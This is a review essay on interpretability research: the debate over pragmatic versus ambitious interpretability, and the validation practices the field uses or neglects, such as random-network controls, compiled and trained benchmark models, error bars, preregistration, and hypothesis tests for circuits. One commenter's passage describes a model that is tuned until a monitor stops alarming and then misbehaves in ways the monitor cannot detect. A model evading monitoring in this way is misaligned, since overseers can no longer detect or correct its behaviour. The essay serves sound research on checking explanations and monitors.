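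In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), the team's leader, uses the Sonnet 4.5 work as a model for this approach. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff.

Yet the Sonnet 4.5 work began without a measurable task. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. The DeepMind team accepts this kind of exploration but recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and stopping if it produces no testable prediction. They think Lindsey's team can relax these rules because it works on new models that few others have studied and has unusually good judgement about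 what to pursue.

### Could understanding pay off later?

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that asking researchers to plan for impact steers them away from such discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. A longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

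*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to sceptics with cases where understanding a network led to a better one. Zeiler and Fergus used their 2013 method to design an image classifier that was the best of its time, and the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of another type of language model. These are real benefits, but Zeiler and Fergus's work dates from the saliency period, so this kind of usefulness doesn't set the newer methods apart from the older ones.

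*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning on future models.

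The essay argues that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanations predict and see whether the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. As a sign of progress, the essay cites circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons in specially trained sparse models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for indirect object identification, a task of roughly similar complexity, needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But these sparse models are built to be readable, and pruning one also produced a small circuit for a nonsense task the model had never learned.

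One commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains far more detail than a person can take in. The commenter added that, in practice, even an approximate account is hard to trust because backup parts take over when researchers remove a component. The commenter still wants this work to continue, because it seems more likely than pragmatic methods to carry over to very different future systems.

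Another defended it by arguing that simple monitors are limited. If developers keep adjusting a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model that behaves badly in ways the monitor can't detect. A deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause instead.

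## Which validation practices has the field adopted, and which has it neglected?

Researchers need to know when an explanation is wrong, whether they want to understand a network fully or only want a useful monitor. Saliency researchers had few ways to find out and mostly judged maps by eye. Interpretability researchers now have at least eight: random-network controls, models with known workings, held-out tests, intervention checks, comparisons with simple methods, uncertainty estimates, human studies and preregistration. No survey seems to cover them all, so the evidence about which of them the field has adopted is uneven.

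### What people have counted

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. About 31 percent of the papers were about concept-based methods such as SAEs, 19 percent about mechanistic interpretability and 18 percent about saliency maps or other feature attribution. The questions covered what a paper claims to do, not how well it does it. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent, so the smaller percentages could be quite inaccurate.

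*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted only the human studies in 18,254 papers found by keyword search.

The one audit limited to mechanistic interpretability is much smaller. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, hand-picked ten papers from 2023 and 2024 and checked whether each included a test that could refute its main causal claim. None had a full test, and three had a partial one. Two people then coded 30 papers from their abstracts alone, which can't show what tests the full papers contain.

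| Practice | Saliency failure it answers | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention checks | Plausible pictures taken as evidence | 56 percent of the 617 papers claim a test of faithfulness, not always an intervention |
| Simple comparison methods | Fast multiplication of methods | 74 percent claim a comparison with existing methods; no count for simple alternatives |
| Uncertainty estimates | Weak validation | Conference checklists ask for them; no count |
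| Random-network controls | Weak validation | Several studies of probes, SAEs and circuits use them; no count |
| Models with known workings | Weak validation | Several benchmarks use them; no count |
| Held-out tests | Plausible pictures taken as evidence | Some benchmarks require them; no count |
| Human studies | Plausible pictures taken as evidence | 11 percent of the 617 papers claim one; 0.7 percent in the keyword count |
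| Preregistration | Weak validation | At least four papers from August to October 2026; no count |

None of the eight practices mainly addresses the fourth failure, which is that people can manipulate explanations. Held-out tests come closest, if the new data include reworded prompts.

### Controls with a known answer

Researchers now apply the random-network controls that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for saliency maps to probes, SAEs, circuits and causal maps. But the best-known examples come from papers written to test a method, such as the study by Korznikov and colleagues, which randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. Researchers who announce a new feature or circuit have less reason to check whether it also appears in a random network.

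The compute required is a weak excuse for skipping the control, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls that need less, including randomising a single block, rotating a layer's activations at random and shuffling the labels. Some need at most one run of the model.

A random network has nothing to find, so it can only expose false discoveries. To test whether a method finds what is there, researchers need a network whose workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler translates each operation in the program into an attention head or a feedforward step, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and arranges the pieces in layers. For example, in a model compiled to track the fraction of characters so far that are "x", a feedforward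 step marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

*TracrBench* (2024) argues that Tracr has seen limited adoption because its programs are hard to write and a good test needs many models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, and none of its features overlap.

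In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They matched each step of a circuit to a part of the model. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs in both the circuit and the model, and penalised any difference between the resulting outputs. They also swapped activations in the unmatched parts of the model, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, a model could give every answer correctly while still relying on the unmatched parts.

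On 16 of these models, EAP was poor at finding the known circuits, while EAP-IG was competitive with a slower method that tests connections by patching them. Hanna and colleagues had also found EAP-IG better than EAP in GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that the artificial models are realistic enough to be useful, although each does only one small task.

SAE researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical small test, with 100 random directions in 50 dimensions and exactly five active at a time. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider most such tests too small, too unrealistic and too different from one another. Their benchmark, which Chanin later used to audit SAEBench, includes features that are correlated or occur only alongside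 a more general feature. Tests on it showed that matching pursuit SAEs improve their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

### Explanations that make predictions

In a held-out test, researchers check an explanation on data they didn't use to produce it. This is ordinary practice in machine learning, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps a private test set for it. People who automate interpretability research now include such tests in their instructions to models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to test its hypotheses on new prompts as well as the original ones. Nobody seems to have counted how often human researchers do the same.

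Newer methods have probably adopted intervention checks more thoroughly than any other validation practice. The agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) must test each hypothesis with a causal experiment and start again if the result refutes it. *Mechanist* (2026) compares how well automated systems reproduce 16 interpretability papers, and its grading checks whether a system tested causal claims by intervening instead of relying on correlations.

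Lin and Liu object that researchers often stop at a good score and don't state what their causal claims assume, for example that a patch didn't switch on a normally idle pathway. They judged that the researchers in five of ten papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating it from such assumptions. One person made these judgements. When two people coded a larger sample, they agreed on this question 77 percent of the time. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions in a numbered section and test each one, or at least say what finding would count against it.

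Comparisons with existing methods are also common, but they can fail to expose a weak method. Of the 617 papers, 77 percent presented a new method as their main contribution. Researchers who compare a new SAE only with older SAEs can show progress without finding out whether a plain probe does better. Separate studies such as *AxBench* compared steering methods with simpler alternatives, and prompting worked best.

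### Error bars, people and plans made in advance

On a common conference checklist, authors state whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces, they should also state which source of variation the error bars capture. The answers vary in quality. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. In its checklist answer, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) states only that all error bars are much smaller than the effects and that all effects are significant.

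Error bars over random seeds can also miss most of the uncertainty. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. About half produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers are responsible and how widely the behaviour is spread. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, the chance that two of them give different statements is

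$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers, $F$ is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Mahale's result was 0.73, and of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other placed the same behaviour in late layers. Fixing the random seed, which chose the prompts, lowered $F$ by only 0.001, while fixing the measure of the circuit's performance lowered it by 0.14.

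The 0.73 partly reflects circuit size, because the statements mention it. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they pointed to, $F$ fell to 0.27. That is still a lot of disagreement about a basic finding, though it comes from one model and one task.

The evidence of neglect is clearest for human studies. The 11 percent and 0.7 percent figures differ so much partly because Suh and colleagues counted any paper with the right keywords. In a check of 2025 papers from a language conference and a vision conference, about 19 percent claimed a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues want these studies to measure whether an explanation helps someone do a task rather than whether people find it convincing. They exempt research that aims only to understand networks, so the neglect matters less for a paper on induction heads than for a tool that auditors will use.

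In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44 percent said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and about 24 percent hadn't checked whether it was correct. Most had used feature attribution, so the survey is better evidence about the continuing use of saliency-era tools than about SAEs or circuits.

Preregistration means fixing the predictions and the analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one looks right. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Mahale set numerical thresholds in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome. Chen wrote out three possible outcomes before extending a test from 40 neurons to 400, and listed where the study later departed from the plan. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports every preregistered prediction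 that failed.

These are good examples, but researchers usually keep such plans in their own files, not in an independent registry. Mahale's paper is dated six days after its thresholds were set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists preregistration among the practices the field could adopt.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

The same paper proposes a framework that covers most of these practices. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like the result of an opinion poll. A researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

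$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, such as what the network outputs after a particular ablation, and $\mu$ sets the weight of each question. The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the answer predicted from the explanation is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between them. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness are special cases. In this framework, an explanation can fail in four ways.

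| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A different sample of prompts gives a different circuit | More data, repeated runs, corrections for testing many things at once |
| Poor fit | Every linear probe does badly because the model doesn't store the property as a direction | A different kind of explanation |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both preserve the behaviour | More varied interventions, or fewer permitted explanations |
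| A claim that outruns the measurement | A probe can read a property, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it | A suitable null model, or a narrower claim |

The paper describes the third failure as the deepest, because collecting more of the same data doesn't fix it. Its example is another model with two equal paths. Units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ordinary faithfulness can't distinguish a circuit with only A from one with only B, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size.

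An extra experiment distinguishes the candidate circuits. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real model outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches every result. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

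The paper recommends six steps:

1. State the behaviour, the inputs, the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports only one explanation, and if it doesn't, report all the candidates.
4. Show how much the result varies with the data, the seed and the choices made in the analysis.
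5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

It calls for researchers to be able to say what they chose if asked, but not for every paper to write out the formula. The third step is the hardest. Mahale's analysis found 3,218 distinct circuits for one task, and listing them all would explain very little.

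### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names one earlier study as the closest existing version of the testing it wants. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into claims that an experiment can refute. They proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. They allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
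- **Independence:** After the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** The circuit should contain no useless connections. To see what a useless connection looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of those paths.

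They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
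| Completing a year later than the one in the prompt | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are a check on the tests themselves, because a fair test should pass a circuit that is known to be right. Two circuits from GPT-2 small contained many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the indirect object circuit and about half of the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness.

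Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The discovered circuits therefore captured something real about the models, although they weren't complete and minimal mechanisms.

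A pass on the strict tests is weaker evidence than a fail. A circuit passes when the data don't refute it, so a test with few prompts is easy to pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the first two tests would miss a real fault. The equivalence test checks only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not by how much, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass.

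### Objections to more testing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from formal tests, agreeing that they would slow down work meant to generate hypotheses. But readers can't always tell which results were exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) addresses this by labelling every test as preregistered, post hoc, exploratory or a pilot. One of its preregistered tests, on variants of maths problems, showed a gain of 6.4 points, below the 8.25-point threshold set in advance, and the paper lists the result as unclear.

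A random control can also be the wrong one. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale found that the discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with $F$ at 0.27 against 0.42. Mahale's first comparison had suggested the opposite, at 0.73 against 0.68, but a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component of GPT-2 small, so all the large random circuits produced the same statement. Researchers should still use controls, but they should choose them carefully and say what they control for.

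Requirements can become a formality, as the checklist answer in *Retrieval is Enough* suggests. Lin and Liu expect the same problem with their own proposal, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from standard phrases.

Others think better methods will matter more than better statistics, because deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models' accuracy improving, while explainability researchers have no comparably clear sign of progress. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many improvements so far, such as limits on how flexible a probe can be, were statistical remedies.

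Statistical tests would not have made plain EAP as accurate as EAP-IG, and only a new experiment can separate the circuits for A and B. But researchers need tests to recognise a better method. An earlier comparison of two circuit-finding methods, one that patches connections and one that learns which components to keep, had been much less conclusive. Gupta and colleagues could settle the question in favour of patching (p ≈ 0.0004) because they had networks with known circuits and a significance test.
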